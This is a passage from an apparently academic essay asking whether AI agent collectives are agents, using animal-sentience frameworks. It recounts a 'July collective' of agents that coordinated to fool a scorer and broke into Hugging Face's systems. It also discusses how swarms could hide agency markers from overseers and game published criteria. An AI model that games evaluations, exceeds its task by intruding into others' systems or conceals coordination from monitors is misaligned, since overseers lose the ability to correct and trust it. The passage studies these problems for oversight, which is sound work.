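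That seems unfair to List, who appeals to what social scientists need in order to explain events as well as to everyday speech. The real disagreement is about what the combining rule produces. A panel that votes separately on each condition for liability can find a firm liable even when every panel member would have cleared it. Spiegel can say that the verdict still comes entirely from the members and the rule. List can accept that and reply that the verdict isn't any member's view, so we have to ascribe it to the panel. Both positions are defensible, so Spiegel's view belongs in the zone of reasonable disagreement as well.

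Spiegel's approach asks whether the agents in the July collective were more like a group sheltering from the same storm or a group hunting together. Their shared predicament suggests the storm, and their division of labour suggests the hunt. Either way, an overseer who followed Spiegel would study the agents' individual aims and how the message board combined them, and one who followed List would want much the same information.

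### Accounts that require a self-maintaining individual

Enactivists, who take living things as their model of agency, hold that an agent must first be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. Applying this to groups, Lewis-Martin argues that a group is an agent only if its constituent processes actively produce and sustain it, so that the group runs down or fails if any of them stops. Apple survived the death of Steve Jobs because he filled a role that the company could fill again. A business needs customers as an animal needs food, but the customers are not part of the business. Reading groups and couples share intentions, but Lewis-Martin regards them as no more than the sum of their members.

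Many enactivists would exclude AI, since they ground agency in the organisation of living bodies. Fourie reports that Xabier Barandiaran and a colleague applied enactivist conditions to current large language models and concluded that the models are not agents. This does not settle whether groups of such models are agents. Lewis-Martin counts single-celled organisms as agents, although the molecules in a cell are not, so his account does not seem to require an agent's parts to be agents. A swarm could therefore in principle be an agent even if none of its members is.

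The July collective probably doesn't. Its members handed work on to newcomers, which is a little like a firm replacing its staff. But OpenAI launched the agents and decided how long each could run, and the collective did nothing to keep new agents coming. The new message board that followed OpenAI's repairs looks more like the founding of a second group than the survival of the first. An AI collective that rented its own computers and launched its own members would have a much stronger claim.

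Another common objection to AI agency is that people set the goals. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) summarises a symposium held in Montreal in May 2026, where the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre contrasted AI systems, whose goals come from outside, with agents that pursue their own ends. Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, who are also shaped by their biology and upbringing. The July agents fit neither position neatly, because OpenAI told them to retrieve flags but nobody told them to fool the scorer.

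Enactivism also belongs in the zone of reasonable disagreement, both as an account of living things and in Lewis-Martin's version for groups. Its stricter versions would become unreasonable only if their supporters refused to consider any evidence about machines.

### Is there a meta-consensus?

A meta-consensus on group agency would require most experts to take the same range of accounts seriously, and there is little sign that they do. The closest thing to a consensus is a shared definition. Lewis-Martin argues that List and Pettit, Tollefsen and other theorists all take an agent to be, at minimum, a system that does something in its environment in pursuit of a goal. This definition leaves open whether any group fits it, and Spiegel thinks none does. Participants in the Montreal symposium also debated whether function alone can be enough for agency or whether agency requires a body, and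 they did not reach agreement.

Even if the experts agreed on a list, they could not arrange it as neatly as Birch arranges R1 to R5. The table shows how each account would classify three cases. Some of these classifications are extrapolations that the theorists have not made.

| Account | A bacterium | A company | An AI collective with shared goals that depends on an operator to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
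| Functional | Only if it represents its surroundings | Agent | Agent |
| Predictive | Agent if that predicts it best | Agent | Agent if that predicts it best |
| Velasquez | Not unless it is conscious | As if only | As if only |
| Enactivist | Agent | Agent | Probably not |

An enactivist counts a bacterium as an agent even though it may fail the functional test, but probably doesn't count the AI collective, which passes. Neither account is more cautious in every case, so an overseer cannot err on the safe side by choosing the most inclusive one.

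Evidence also bears on these accounts differently than on theories of sentience. The discovery that people can be conscious without a cerebellum counts against any theory that places sentience there. It is hard to think of a discovery that would count against Velasquez's account in the same way. He and List could agree on everything that happened inside a firm and still disagree about whether the firm intended it. Evidence might count against List's account if someone explained the behaviour of firms and states equally well without treating them as agents. Spiegel hopes to do this, but it is a long research programme. Lakhany's objection is therefore more damaging here than in the case of sentience, because Birch can exclude biopsychism by asking for evidence, whereas the disagreement about groups is partly over what would count as evidence.

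I can still propose a range and see who objects. Mine would include the functional account, the predictive account with its restriction, the enactivist account, and the view that groups are never literally agents. It would exclude the view that interaction is enough for group agency and the view that no evidence about machines could ever matter. Size would not be enough either, since the number of agents and messages in July is about as uninformative as the number of neurons in the cerebellum.

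### Three kinds of doubt

People can be unsure whether a collective is an agent because they lack facts, because they hold rival theories, or because the concept of an agent is vague. These kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse, and the July attack involved all three.

Some facts are unknown, such as whether the project would have survived if the chief coordinator had stopped on its first day. A closer reading of the transcripts or a controlled experiment could answer questions like this.

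Even if researchers had read every transcript and run every experiment, Spiegel could still conclude that the agents were individuals with synchronised intentions, while a follower of List might conclude that the group had goals of its own. Because they would disagree about theory rather than facts, only philosophical argument could resolve the disagreement, and it may never do so.

Finally, even if everyone also adopted List's theory, it could still be unclear whether a group is an agent. The agents had a custom of posting vetoes, which some respected and others ignored. The theory would leave open how many must respect the custom before the group has a way of making decisions, and how long a goal must last before it belongs to the group. There is no reason to expect precise answers, just as there is no precise number of hairs that separates bald men from the rest. A reading group that acquires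 a treasurer, then a constitution, then a publishing arm with staff and contracts can go from not being an agent to being one, and there need not be a particular meeting at which it changes.

Birch discusses the same possibility for sentience. Some theorists think there must be a moment, in evolution or in the womb, when experience begins, even if the first experience is extremely faint. Others think there is a period in which there is no fact about whether a creature is conscious. Birch once thought that a sharp boundary was unbelievable if consciousness is physical. He now doubts this, because it is just as puzzling how a long series of small changes could turn an unconscious creature into a conscious one, and he regards both views as reasonable. Powell and Mikhalevich (2020), replying to critics of their work on invertebrate minds, also consider the possibility that sentience is all-or-nothing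 and still continuously distributed across nature.

There may always be a hidden fact about whether a crab feels anything that our evidence has not reached. There is much less reason to believe in such a fact about a group, since nobody needs to suppose that a publishing company feels anything. On List's account, a group's agency depends on how it is organised, and groups can be more or less organised.

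### What if "agent" means several things?

Some materialists suspect that "sentience" has no single meaning to discover. Birch compares them to people watching a town's residents argue about "what it's like around here". One resident has a theory of the local economy, another of the architecture and a third of the local government. Each has understood something real, and it is pointless to argue over who has captured what the place is really like. On this view, "consciousness" may refer to several brain processes that usually occur together. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Sid Kouider and Hakwan Lau, for example, distinguish making information widely available within the brain from monitoring one's own thinking.

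Birch invites these materialists to accept the meta-consensus for now, reading "sentience" as shorthand for a family of processes. But he thinks that if sentience matters morally, they will later have to decide which process makes it matter, and he sees no acceptable way to do so. An AI might have one process but not another, and people would need to know whether they were allowed to hurt it.

A similar view of group agency faces much less difficulty. Perhaps "group agent" refers to several things that usually go together in firms and states, such as lasting goals, a way of making decisions, and the ability to replace lost members. Sebo takes a related approach to AI systems in general, distinguishing minimal agency (pursuing goals and adapting) from intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency, which adds the ability to reflect on and revise them. He recommends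 asking which capacities matter for the question at hand rather than whether a system is really an agent.

To stop a swarm, overseers need to know whether it will replace the agents they shut down, and to predict it, they need to know whether its shared notes steer what its members do. They can answer both questions without agreeing on which property should count as agency, because neither question depends on what the group feels.

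### Possibility without missing facts

A group is an agency candidate only if there is enough evidence of possible group agency. The word "possible" makes good sense when facts are missing, because the group may have a goal that nobody has noticed. It also makes reasonable sense when serious theories compete, because any of them might be right. It is much harder to understand when the only remaining doubt is due to vagueness. If a man is borderline bald and we have counted every hair, it would be strange to say there is a realistic possibility that he is bald, as though we might still find out that he is.

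Some philosophers would disagree, because they think vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. If they are right, the possibility is real, but no evidence could tell us which side of the boundary a swarm is on, so an overseer would gain nothing by accepting their view.

A better solution is to change the definition so that a collective whose status is vague counts as a candidate if at least one reasonable way of drawing the line would include it. This keeps the point of candidacy, which is to make people consider precautions. It also makes every vague case a candidate automatically, including any loosely organised team of AI systems that does office work. Considering precautions for one such team takes little effort, but a developer running thousands would need to start with those that could do serious damage.

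The category of investigation priority can't be repaired in a similar way, because once every relevant fact is known, more study would only postpone the decision about where to draw the line. An overseer should therefore ask what kind of doubt remains before paying for an investigation. Doubt about the July collective still comes partly from a lack of facts.

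## What evidence would justify treating a collective as a possible agent?

Overseers who lack facts about a collective need to know which facts to look for. Animal researchers faced the same problem with crabs, so they drew up a list of markers and a rule for reaching an overall judgement from it.

### Eight criteria for sentience

Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, revised a list of criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. The older list included opioid receptors, but an invertebrate might dull pain with some other chemical. It also included any response to injury that worked like a human's. Pulling a hand off a hot stove would meet that criterion, even though the reflex starts before the person feels any pain. The team replaced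 these items with criteria that allow for other kinds of bodies and that simple reflexes cannot meet.

| Criterion | What the animal has or does | Confidence for octopuses | Confidence for true crabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli | Very high | High |
| Integrative brain regions | Has brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high |
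| Integrated nociception | Has nerve pathways that link the receptors to those regions | High | Low |
| Analgesia | Responds differently to harm under painkillers, anaesthetics or its own equivalent chemicals | High | Very high |
| Motivational trade-offs | Weighs harm against a possible reward | Medium | Low |
| Flexible self-protection | Tends or guards the injured part of its body | Very high | Very high |
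| Associative learning | Links harm with neutral signals, or learns new ways to avoid it | Very high | High |
| Analgesia preference | Seeks out pain relief when injured | High | Very low |

The criteria from nociceptors to analgesia concern the nervous system, and the other four concern behaviour. "High confidence" means that the evidence convinced the team, although some reasonable doubt remained. "Low confidence" means only that the evidence was thin or poor. The team never had high confidence that any of the animals failed a criterion, but they noted that Defra had chosen cephalopods and decapods because they seemed plausible cases. A review of jellyfish might have found with high confidence that they failed some criteria.

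The team graded the evidence for each animal's sentience by counting the criteria that the animal met with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight is very strong evidence, five or six strong, three or four substantial, and two some evidence. If an animal meets one or none, its sentience is unknown, or unlikely if good experiments show that it lacks the other features. Octopuses meet seven criteria and true crabs five. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, a later journal article that applies the same framework, also reports five for true crabs. The team thought that the law should treat animals with strong evidence as sentient. The law might reasonably do the same for animals with only substantial evidence, for instance if the evidence is stronger for better-studied relatives.

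The team checked the list against animals whose status few people dispute. Laboratory rats satisfy every criterion, and sea anemones satisfy none convincingly. The team chose not to give the criteria numerical weights, which it thought would be somewhat arbitrary, and called the scale a rule of thumb.

An animal's grade can depend on one experiment. The evidence that octopuses seek pain relief comes from Crook's study, in which octopuses injured with acid came to prefer the chamber where they had received an anaesthetic. In a later update, *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out that Crook had no group of octopuses that received the acid and then salt water instead of the anaesthetic. Without that group, the study can't rule out that the octopuses preferred the second chamber only because it was not the one where they had been in pain. Schnell's team,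 which includes all five researchers from the 2021 review, lowered their confidence on this criterion to medium. They still credit octopuses with seven criteria in their abstract, but with six in their discussion. Six would lower the evidence from very strong to strong on the 2021 scale.

### How many signs are enough?

In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) use a historical example to defend five criteria as the bar for legal protection, a choice hardly anyone had defended before. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds, except those used in research and farming. Fischer and colleagues estimate that the research available in 1969, mostly on pigeons, would have satisfied only three of the framework's eight criteria with high confidence. If Congress was right to act on that evidence, a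 bar of five, which adult flies and cockroaches now pass by satisfying six, can hardly be too low.

Fischer and colleagues reject the objection that Congress didn't need the experiments because birds were obviously sentient. They answer that this was much less obvious when Congress acted, since many psychologists were behaviourists and many people thought that consciousness required language or a neocortex, neither of which birds have. They are right about the history, but we are judging the decision after fifty years in which the evidence happened to favour birds, and a decision can turn out well without having been justified at the time. The argument also depends on a past decision that almost everybody now approves of, and there is no such decision about AI collectives. An overseer can therefore use the idea of a list, but can't take the number five from this argument.

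Even "strong evidence" does not imply that an animal is more likely than not to be sentient. The threshold of five criteria is meant to show when some precaution is due. Fischer and colleagues accept that things that feel nothing can satisfy several criteria. Unconscious people have nociceptors and respond to painkillers, and rats without a functioning higher brain still protect their injuries in flexible ways.

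The counting rule also gives no weight to evidence of moderate quality. An animal with medium confidence on all eight criteria would score zero, the same as an animal that nobody had studied. The 2021 team allowed for extra caution where many criteria are uncertain, but the count does not include it. The philosopher Rachael Brown raised a similar problem in a commentary on Birch's 2017 rules, which required at least one credible indicator. She argues that precaution can be reasonable when several weak lines of evidence converge, even if none is statistically significant alone, and rejects the charge that this is unscientific.

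Brown's point depends on the lines of evidence being independent. Three witnesses who each glimpsed a burglar make a good case, but not if two of them are repeating what the third told them. In a foreword to the 2021 review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wondered whether the two criteria about painkillers tend to be met together. Fischer and colleagues suggest giving criteria different weights, partly to avoid this double counting. They would also count it against an animal when good experiments show that it lacks a feature. The current scale gives a zero both when an animal fails a test and when nobody has run the test.

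Counting how many of the eight criteria an animal meets gives little guidance on what to do for it. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, a commentary on Birch's book, recommends first using the criteria to establish that an animal's welfare is at stake, then profiling its experience across five domains to show how captivity might impoverish its life. The same two steps would suit AI collectives. An overseer needs some threshold for taking a swarm seriously as a possible agent, but two swarms just above it could differ in every respect that matters for controlling them.

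### Defining an agency candidate

An adaptation for groups can keep most of Birch's wording. A collective is an agency candidate if there is a body of evidence that

- makes group agency a realistic possibility, which it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions about overseeing the collective, and
- is rich enough for overseers to identify the risks that the collective would pose as an agent, and to design and assess precautions.

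A collective that does not qualify as a candidate is an investigation priority if further study could plausibly make it one and people use it in ways that might call for precautions if it did qualify.

The main change is that the risk now runs from the collective to people. "Realistic possibility" also needs a reference point, and the obvious choice is the range of serious accounts of group agency.

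The phrase "body of evidence" is harder to apply to AI swarms than to animals, because the evidence about octopuses is in journals that anyone can read, while the evidence about a swarm is usually in the private logs of the company that runs it. If only known evidence counted, a developer could keep its swarms out of the category by never looking at the logs, or by deleting them. The evidence should therefore include whatever the developer holds or could easily collect.

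### Five markers of group agency

The theories and studies of group agency suggest at least five markers. None of their originators proposed them for this purpose.

One kind of evidence is a goal that survives the replacement of members, as in Lewis-Martin's example of Apple after Steve Jobs. This evidence can mislead when the members are copies of one model, because every newcomer may already have its own reason to pursue the goal. The goal would then survive replacements without belonging to the group. Better evidence is a newcomer that takes up the goal although its own task gives it no reason to.

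Another kind of evidence is that the group corrects its inconsistencies, as List and Pettit's voting panel had to do to have a coherent view. Consistency alone is poor evidence in AI systems, because copies of one model often agree anyway. An overseer should look for cases where members posted conflicting claims or plans, the group settled on one, and the members who had favoured the other acted on the group's choice.

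Shared memory corresponds to List's requirement that an agent represent how things are. Many groups have shared records without being agents, such as the users of a library. Shared memory is stronger evidence of agency if a change to the record alters what members do across the group, including members who had no contact with whoever wrote it.

In Tomasello's account, complementary roles distinguish antelope hunters from chimpanzees. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a study of groups of language models, offers a way to measure such roles.

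The last marker is a group-level response to obstacles. A group agent that meets an obstacle can change its method in a way that requires several members to change their parts together. By contrast, when a railway station closes, each commuter finds another route without any group plan. This marker draws on *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, in which Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond treat adaptation to changed circumstances as a condition of agency.

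Rats and sea anemones served as checks on the criteria for sentience, and companies and crowds can do the same here. A well-run company shows all five markers, people sheltering from a storm show none, and markets show some. A market's members specialise, new suppliers replace bankrupt ones, prices record what traders have learned, and goods find another route when a canal closes. But a market has no goal of its own, and nothing in it corrects the inconsistency when one trader bets on a rise and another on a fall. Markets therefore test these markers in roughly the way that the rat without a higher brain tests the criteria for sentience. This is a reason to give more weight to persistent goals and the correction of inconsistency, and to avoid a rule such as "any three of five", especially as some AI collectives may be organised as markets.

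### Measuring coordination in a guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent LLMs* describes an experiment in which groups of language-model agents play a guessing game without talking. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the whole group is told only "too high" or "too low". If every agent reacts to "too high" in the same way, the group will tend to overshoot and swing back. It does better if the members settle into different adjustments that fit together.

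The researchers compared three versions of the game. Agents in the control groups received plain instructions. In the second version, each agent also received a persona, a short description of a character to adopt. The third version added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The analysis looks for synergy, which is information that several things carry together and none of them carries alone. Suppose a light is on only when two switches are in different positions. Knowing the position of one switch tells you nothing about the light, and knowing both tells you everything. The opposite is redundancy, as when two thermometers in one room give the same reading. The study measures synergy over time in three ways:

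- whether the group's overall result predicts its later result better than any single agent does
- whether pairs of agents jointly carry information about the future that neither carries alone
- whether three agents together predict the group's result better than the best pair among them

The researchers also shuffled the data in two ways to distinguish real coordination from agents merely changing at the same time. One shuffle broke the link between each agent and its own history, and the other broke the alignment between agents.

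With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, the first two measures were positive in every version of the game, including the control. The control groups showed strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment between agents. Personas gave the agents stable differences, and adding the instruction to think about others made those differences complementary in pursuit of the target. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only together, which suggests that a good group needs members who share an aim and contribute different things. Groups running on Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, mostly failed. They swung back and forth over time and showed little sign of complementary roles, and the instruction to think about others made them do worse than the control.

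The study concludes that instructions can turn a "mere aggregate" into a "higher-order collective". This is weaker than claiming that the group is an agent. The experimenters chose the goal and gave it to every agent, so the game can't show whether a group has a goal of its own. Because of the positive scores in the control groups, an overseer who used synergy as an alarm would also have flagged groups with hardly any coordination. The method can still provide evidence of complementary roles in groups whose members exchange no messages, which an investigator reading transcripts might easily miss.

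### Can one agent stand in for many?

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* takes a behavioural approach to whether a group is a single agent. Under this approach, a group is a collective agent if a model that treats its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what the group does.

The mathematical tool is causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple model of a system is faithful to a detailed one. Imagine a detailed model of a firm, with every employee in it, and a simple model in which "the firm" chooses a price to maximise profit. To compare them you need two translations. One (written τ) turns the detailed outcomes, such as who did what, into the simple outcome, the price. The other (written ω) turns changes to the detailed system, such as new bonuses for the sales staff, into changes to the simple one, such as a different profit target. The simple model is a valid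 abstraction if the order of the steps makes no difference. You can make the change in the detailed model and then translate the result, or translate the change and then run the simple model, and you should get the same probabilities either way:

P<sub>detailed</sub>(τ(outcome) after change *y*) = P<sub>simple</sub>(outcome after change ω(*y*))

The description has to hold both when the system is left alone and under every change the translation covers. So a description that fits everything the group has done so far may still be wrong about what happens when somebody interferes.

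The main example is a common design in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. An "actor" chooses actions, and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's objective is accuracy. Neither has the reward itself as its objective, but together they behave as though they were seeking it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction of the pair.

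Whether to treat the actor and the critic as a single agent matters for safety because the reward depends on the state of the world, which the system can influence. Applying a standard incentive test to each separately suggests that neither has an incentive to manipulate that state. The combined agent does have one, which an auditor who checked only the parts would miss.

Defining an agent as anything that acts rationally according to a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, risks making everything an agent. A stone would qualify if we said it valued all outcomes equally, because anything it did would then be rational. Since that description fits any behavior, it can't help us predict what the stone will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a "non-trivial" agent, which must also follow different policies in at least two different sets of circumstances. The stone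 fails this test because it does the same thing whatever happens around it.

Even with the extra condition, something that changed its policy for no reason could pass if we assumed it was indifferent to every outcome, since all policies would then be equally good to it. An overseer would still have to ask whether calling the group an agent adds any predictions.

The paper also proves a result that could help rule out agency. Roughly, if each member keeps to the same policy whatever policies the others adopt, and the simple model preserves all the information that the group acts on, the group cannot be a non-trivial agent. It is not obvious how to apply this to language models, because someone has to decide what counts as a model's policy. Its parameters usually stay fixed during a run, but its behaviour towards the other members may change a great deal after it reads a few of their messages.

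To show that collective agency can come in degrees, the researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. Citizens gain from some pollution at home, but less and less as it rises, and they dislike the world total. The researchers then lowered *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. They compared these predictions with a baseline that predicts no change.

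| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (payments make honest voting the best policy) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median (the middle preference wins) | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator (one citizen, drawn by lot, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Every row has the same kind of citizens, so the difference comes from how each country makes decisions. With an orderly voting rule, you can describe what the country wants without referring to its citizens. With a random dictator, you do better by assuming that nothing has changed. That last result is less certain than it looks, because the neural network trained to translate changes among citizens into changes in the country may have failed to learn the translation. The paper presents the simulation as a proof of concept. A swarm of language models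 would be much harder to study, because its members' preferences can't be written as a simple formula.

### Was the July collective an agency candidate?

No one has tried either method on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the evidence for the markers has to come from what the investigators found in the transcripts. The confidence levels below are rough judgements in the style of the 2021 review.

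| Marker | Evidence from July | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal survives replacement | A newcomer took over as chief coordinator, but most newcomers already had reason to want to fool the scorer | Medium |
| Correction of inconsistency | Vetoes settled some conflicts, but agents often ignored them, and one important error guided hundreds of agents for days | Low |
| Shared memory | Hundreds of agents relied on notes that others had left | High |
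| Complementary roles | The coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents ran risky experiments for the others' benefit | High |
| Group-level response to obstruction | Agents changed some habits after mistakes over identity, but the attack faded when a large share of them stopped | Low |

Two high-confidence markers would be a modest score for an animal, and these two are not independent, because the agents shared notes and handed out work through the same message board. The weighting suggested by the example of markets weakens the case further, because the most important markers have only low and medium confidence.

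The collective is still an agency candidate, because the functional and predictive accounts both leave room for treating it as one agent and several imperfect signs support doing so. It was also breaking into another company's systems, which makes it unreasonable to ignore evidence that could reasonably be ignored in a team of agents sorting invoices. The second half of the definition is easier to satisfy, since investigators now have the notes, the assignments and over a thousand transcripts, which is plenty for working out where a precaution could have taken effect.

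In late June the answer would have been different, because OpenAI's responders knew little more than that some agents were using a message board. A group like this, working on hacking tasks, was an investigation priority. Classifying it that way would have been a reason to copy the board, the best evidence of what those agents had been doing, before the July repairs wiped it.

### What exactly is under assessment?

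An AI collective may no longer exist by the time anyone can finish assessing it, whereas a biologist who tests a crab can be confident that crabs will still be there next year. The July collective lasted less than a week, about as long as Wijk and colleagues spent on OpenAI's premises investigating it.

Biologists generalise when there are too many species to study one by one. The decapods include about 15,000 species, and Birch and colleagues warn against demanding separate evidence for each, because most would then count as unknown for lack of study. Nobody demands this for mammals, although much of the evidence about them comes from laboratory rats. Generalising can still go wrong. Fischer and colleagues note that most of the data on the order containing bees and wasps come from fairly large social species, while most species in the order are tiny, solitary, parasitic wasps. They prefer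 to ask how each feature evolved. No one has looked for nociceptors in fleas, for example, but the genes behind them are ancient, and every insect studied so far has some of these genes, so fleas probably do too.

This reasoning works because animals inherit their features from common ancestors, and collectives have no close equivalent. Even when two swarms run on the same model, how their members work together also depends on their instructions, tools, task and the channels between them. In the guessing game, adding one instruction changed how a group's members worked together, and that instruction helped groups running on GPT-4.1 but harmed those running on Llama. Evidence about one swarm is therefore of little use for judging another unless the two are alike in most of these respects.

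The most practical unit to assess is probably the configuration, the combination of model, instructions, tools, task and channels. One run would then count as evidence about other runs with the same configuration, as one crab does about other crabs, and a change to any part would prompt a new assessment. Configurations also have an advantage over species, because a developer can rerun one in a sealed environment with the coordinator removed or a false entry in the shared notes, which would supply the interventions that causal abstraction requires. But the description must cover what agents can do as well as what the designer intended, since the July test was thousands of separate agents with no channel between them only on paper.

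It can also be unclear which agents belong to a collective. A crab's shell marks its boundary, but the July collective could be the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, the 700 or so that joined the attack, or the coordinator and the agents that carried out its assignments. Causal abstraction doesn't settle this, because the investigator has to choose the members of the proposed agent before testing the description. The investigator could test different groupings, and a small core might pass where the whole swarm fails.

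Testing many groupings of agents raises the risk of false positives, a problem also found in animal research. Schnell and colleagues did not place high confidence in a study of nautilus learning, partly because its results were only just significant and the experimenters had not corrected for multiple comparisons. A set of 1,200 agents has more possible subgroups than there are atoms in the observable universe, and some of them will look coordinated by chance. Investigators should choose a few groupings in advance, based on which agents communicated with each other, and test any promising one again on a new run.

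### The gaming problem

An AI system, unlike a crab, may have been trained on the 2021 review, which gives rise to what Birch calls the gaming problem. Whatever criteria people use, the system or its designer may learn them and produce the right signs for that reason. The learning need not be deliberate. Language models train on human writing that includes descriptions of pain and arguments about which behaviour reveals it, so a chatbot that describes its suffering vividly may only be reproducing patterns from that text. Birch advises discounting any marker that we have reason to think has been gamed.

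Birch also suggests looking beneath the behaviour for "deep computational markers". These come from theories that link consciousness to particular kinds of information processing, such as global workspace theory, on which a state is conscious when its content is available throughout the brain. If we found that a system had learned to process information in that way without being designed to, Birch thinks we should regard it as a sentience candidate.

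Talk is also weak evidence of group agency. The July agents wrote about "the collective" and its interests, but people write like that all the time, and a model trained on minutes, manifestos and military orders can easily imitate them. The closest equivalent to a deep marker is the effect of the shared structures on what members do. If an overseer alters an entry in the notes and hundreds of agents change course, that shows the notes guide their behavior, which the agents' talk of a collective could not show.

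A system can say that it is in pain without feeling anything, but a group of agents has to coordinate to pass as a single agent, so the pretence is itself some evidence of collective agency. This doesn't apply when the designer does the faking, for instance by writing a script that makes independent programs appear to deliberate. A designer may want to do this to share the blame with "the collective" when something goes wrong.

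The greater danger is that a collective hides the markers. Future agents could study a published list of agency markers, as the July agents studied the paper on their test. If overseers used the list to decide which swarms to shut down, the agents would have a reason to keep their plans out of the shared notes. A developer who wanted to avoid scrutiny could also design a group to hide the markers, for example by splitting its memory among its members' private files.

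Discounting gamed markers does not help when a collective hides a marker, because there is no marker to discount. An overseer can, however, refuse to treat a missing marker as reassuring when the collective or its developer knew about the list and had something to gain by hiding it. This limits how far the refinement proposed by Fischer and colleagues applies to AI collectives. It makes sense to lower an insect's score when good experiments show that it lacks a feature, since the insect does not know what the experiment is for. A swarm might fail a test because it lacks the feature or because it recognised the test. Overseers could keep some of their tests secret, though this would make it harder for outsiders to check their conclusions.

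## How far can expert panels settle the classification?

If overseers keep some of their tests secret, everyone else has to trust the people who run those tests. Public tests also need trustworthy judges, because somebody has to decide whether the vetoes on the July message board amounted to a way of making decisions. Animal welfare policy usually leaves such judgements to a small group of experts.

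### Five people and 300 studies

Birch, a philosopher, wrote the 2021 review of crabs and octopuses for Defra with four other people. Charlotte Burn worked on animal welfare at the Royal Veterinary College, and Alexandra Schnell studied the minds of cephalopods and crows at Cambridge. Heather Browning had written a doctorate on measuring animal welfare and had worked as a zookeeper. Andrew Crump had studied how human activity affects animals' thinking and emotions. Three of the five already worked together, since Browning and Crump were research officers on a project that Birch led.

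In September 2020, Birch and colleagues held a workshop for people with a stake in the answer. They also put out a call for evidence, which drew replies from fishermen's organisations, the RSPCA and Crustacean Compassion. Robyn Crook, whose octopus experiment the team was assessing, answered queries. Two outside experts reviewed the report, and Birch and colleagues disclose that Defra, the client, chose them.

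The team gave each criterion a confidence level that reflected both the amount and the quality of the evidence. Experiments had shown that severed octopus arms pull back from a pinch or acid but not from a gentle touch, and that some octopus nerve cells fire only in response to damaging force. A doctoral thesis had also found molecular signs of nociceptors in the arm tips, though the team noted that it was not peer-reviewed. The team concluded with very high confidence, meaning no room for reasonable doubt, that octopuses have nociceptors. They had high confidence that the nautilus has them too, mainly because much simpler molluscs do. The table alone does not show which ratings are based on experiments with the animal itself and which on evidence from its relatives.

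The table also hides any disagreement among the authors, because it gives a single level for each criterion. The methods section describes no procedure for handling differences, such as scoring separately before comparing notes. "Medium" could mean that all five had some doubts, or that two were convinced and three were not. If they were split, readers would want to know why.

Some disagreement emerged later, when other researchers published commentaries on the framework. The same five authors replied in *Animal sentience research* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022), reporting that most of the commentaries broadly supported their approach. Schnell's later update, which lowered the team's confidence in Crook's experiment, suggests that a panel should expect to revise its ratings.

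### A standing committee that does not classify

The 2021 review was a one-off commission, whereas the Animal Sentience Committee is permanent. The Act allows it to report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the harm a policy might do to the welfare of sentient animals. It chooses which central government policies to examine, and ministers must answer each report in Parliament within three months. The committee says it focuses on animals' welfare and leaves aside the definition and philosophical meaning of sentience.

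Defra calls the Animal Sentience Committee independent and also hosts it. The Secretary of State appoints its members under the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*. They include an agricultural economist, a practising vet and several animal welfare specialists. The committee was not fully established until 25 May 2023, according to its chair, Michael Seals, in *The role of the Animal Sentience Committee* (2024).

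By April 2026 the committee had published ten reports, on subjects including glue traps, lead ammunition, XL Bully dogs and online safety. None of their titles mentions an invertebrate. The committee's website listed six government responses, and at least one more was not yet due. ShootingUK's *Sentience committee backs deer culling policy* (2026) reported that in November the committee found Defra had paid due regard to welfare in its deer and grey squirrel policies, but wanted a review of shooters' competency. These figures show that the committee is active, but not whether any minister decided differently because of it.

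In January 2026 the committee raised the question of which animals the law covers. It pointed out that octopuses fall under the Sentience Act and the law on animal experiments but not the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against cruelty in England and Wales. Crabs fall under the Sentience Act and the rules on slaughter but not the law on animal experiments or the Animal Welfare Act. The committee also recommended a process for deciding when evidence of sentience should prompt a formal review.

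On 26 November, 126 academics and professionals, including Crump, backed both points in an open letter. The letter, which Veit (2026) reproduces in *Breaking News*, points out that ministers can add insects to the Act but have no standing process for deciding when to consider doing so. The Animal Welfare Committee (2026), a separate advisory body, still listed a review of decapod welfare among projects to start later.

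Britain's permanent committee therefore does not classify animals, and the panel that did has finished its work. This is a problem for insects and would be a much bigger one for AI collectives, because a developer can change a swarm's instructions and tools in an afternoon. A panel on AI collectives would need to be permanent and have the power to reclassify them.

The committee's narrower question, whether a developer has considered how its agents might act together, would still be useful because it is easier to answer than whether those agents form one agent. In early July, the leaders of OpenAI's response did not know that the message board existed, so they could not have answered yes to the narrower question.

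### The 1994 task force

Experts can also agree too readily. In 1994 five American medical societies in neurology and paediatrics convened a task force on the persistent vegetative state. Patients in this state sleep and wake, and may groan or grimace, but show no sign of voluntary action. The task force stated that awareness of pain arises in the cortex, the outer part of the brain, and that these patients were "unaware and insensate".

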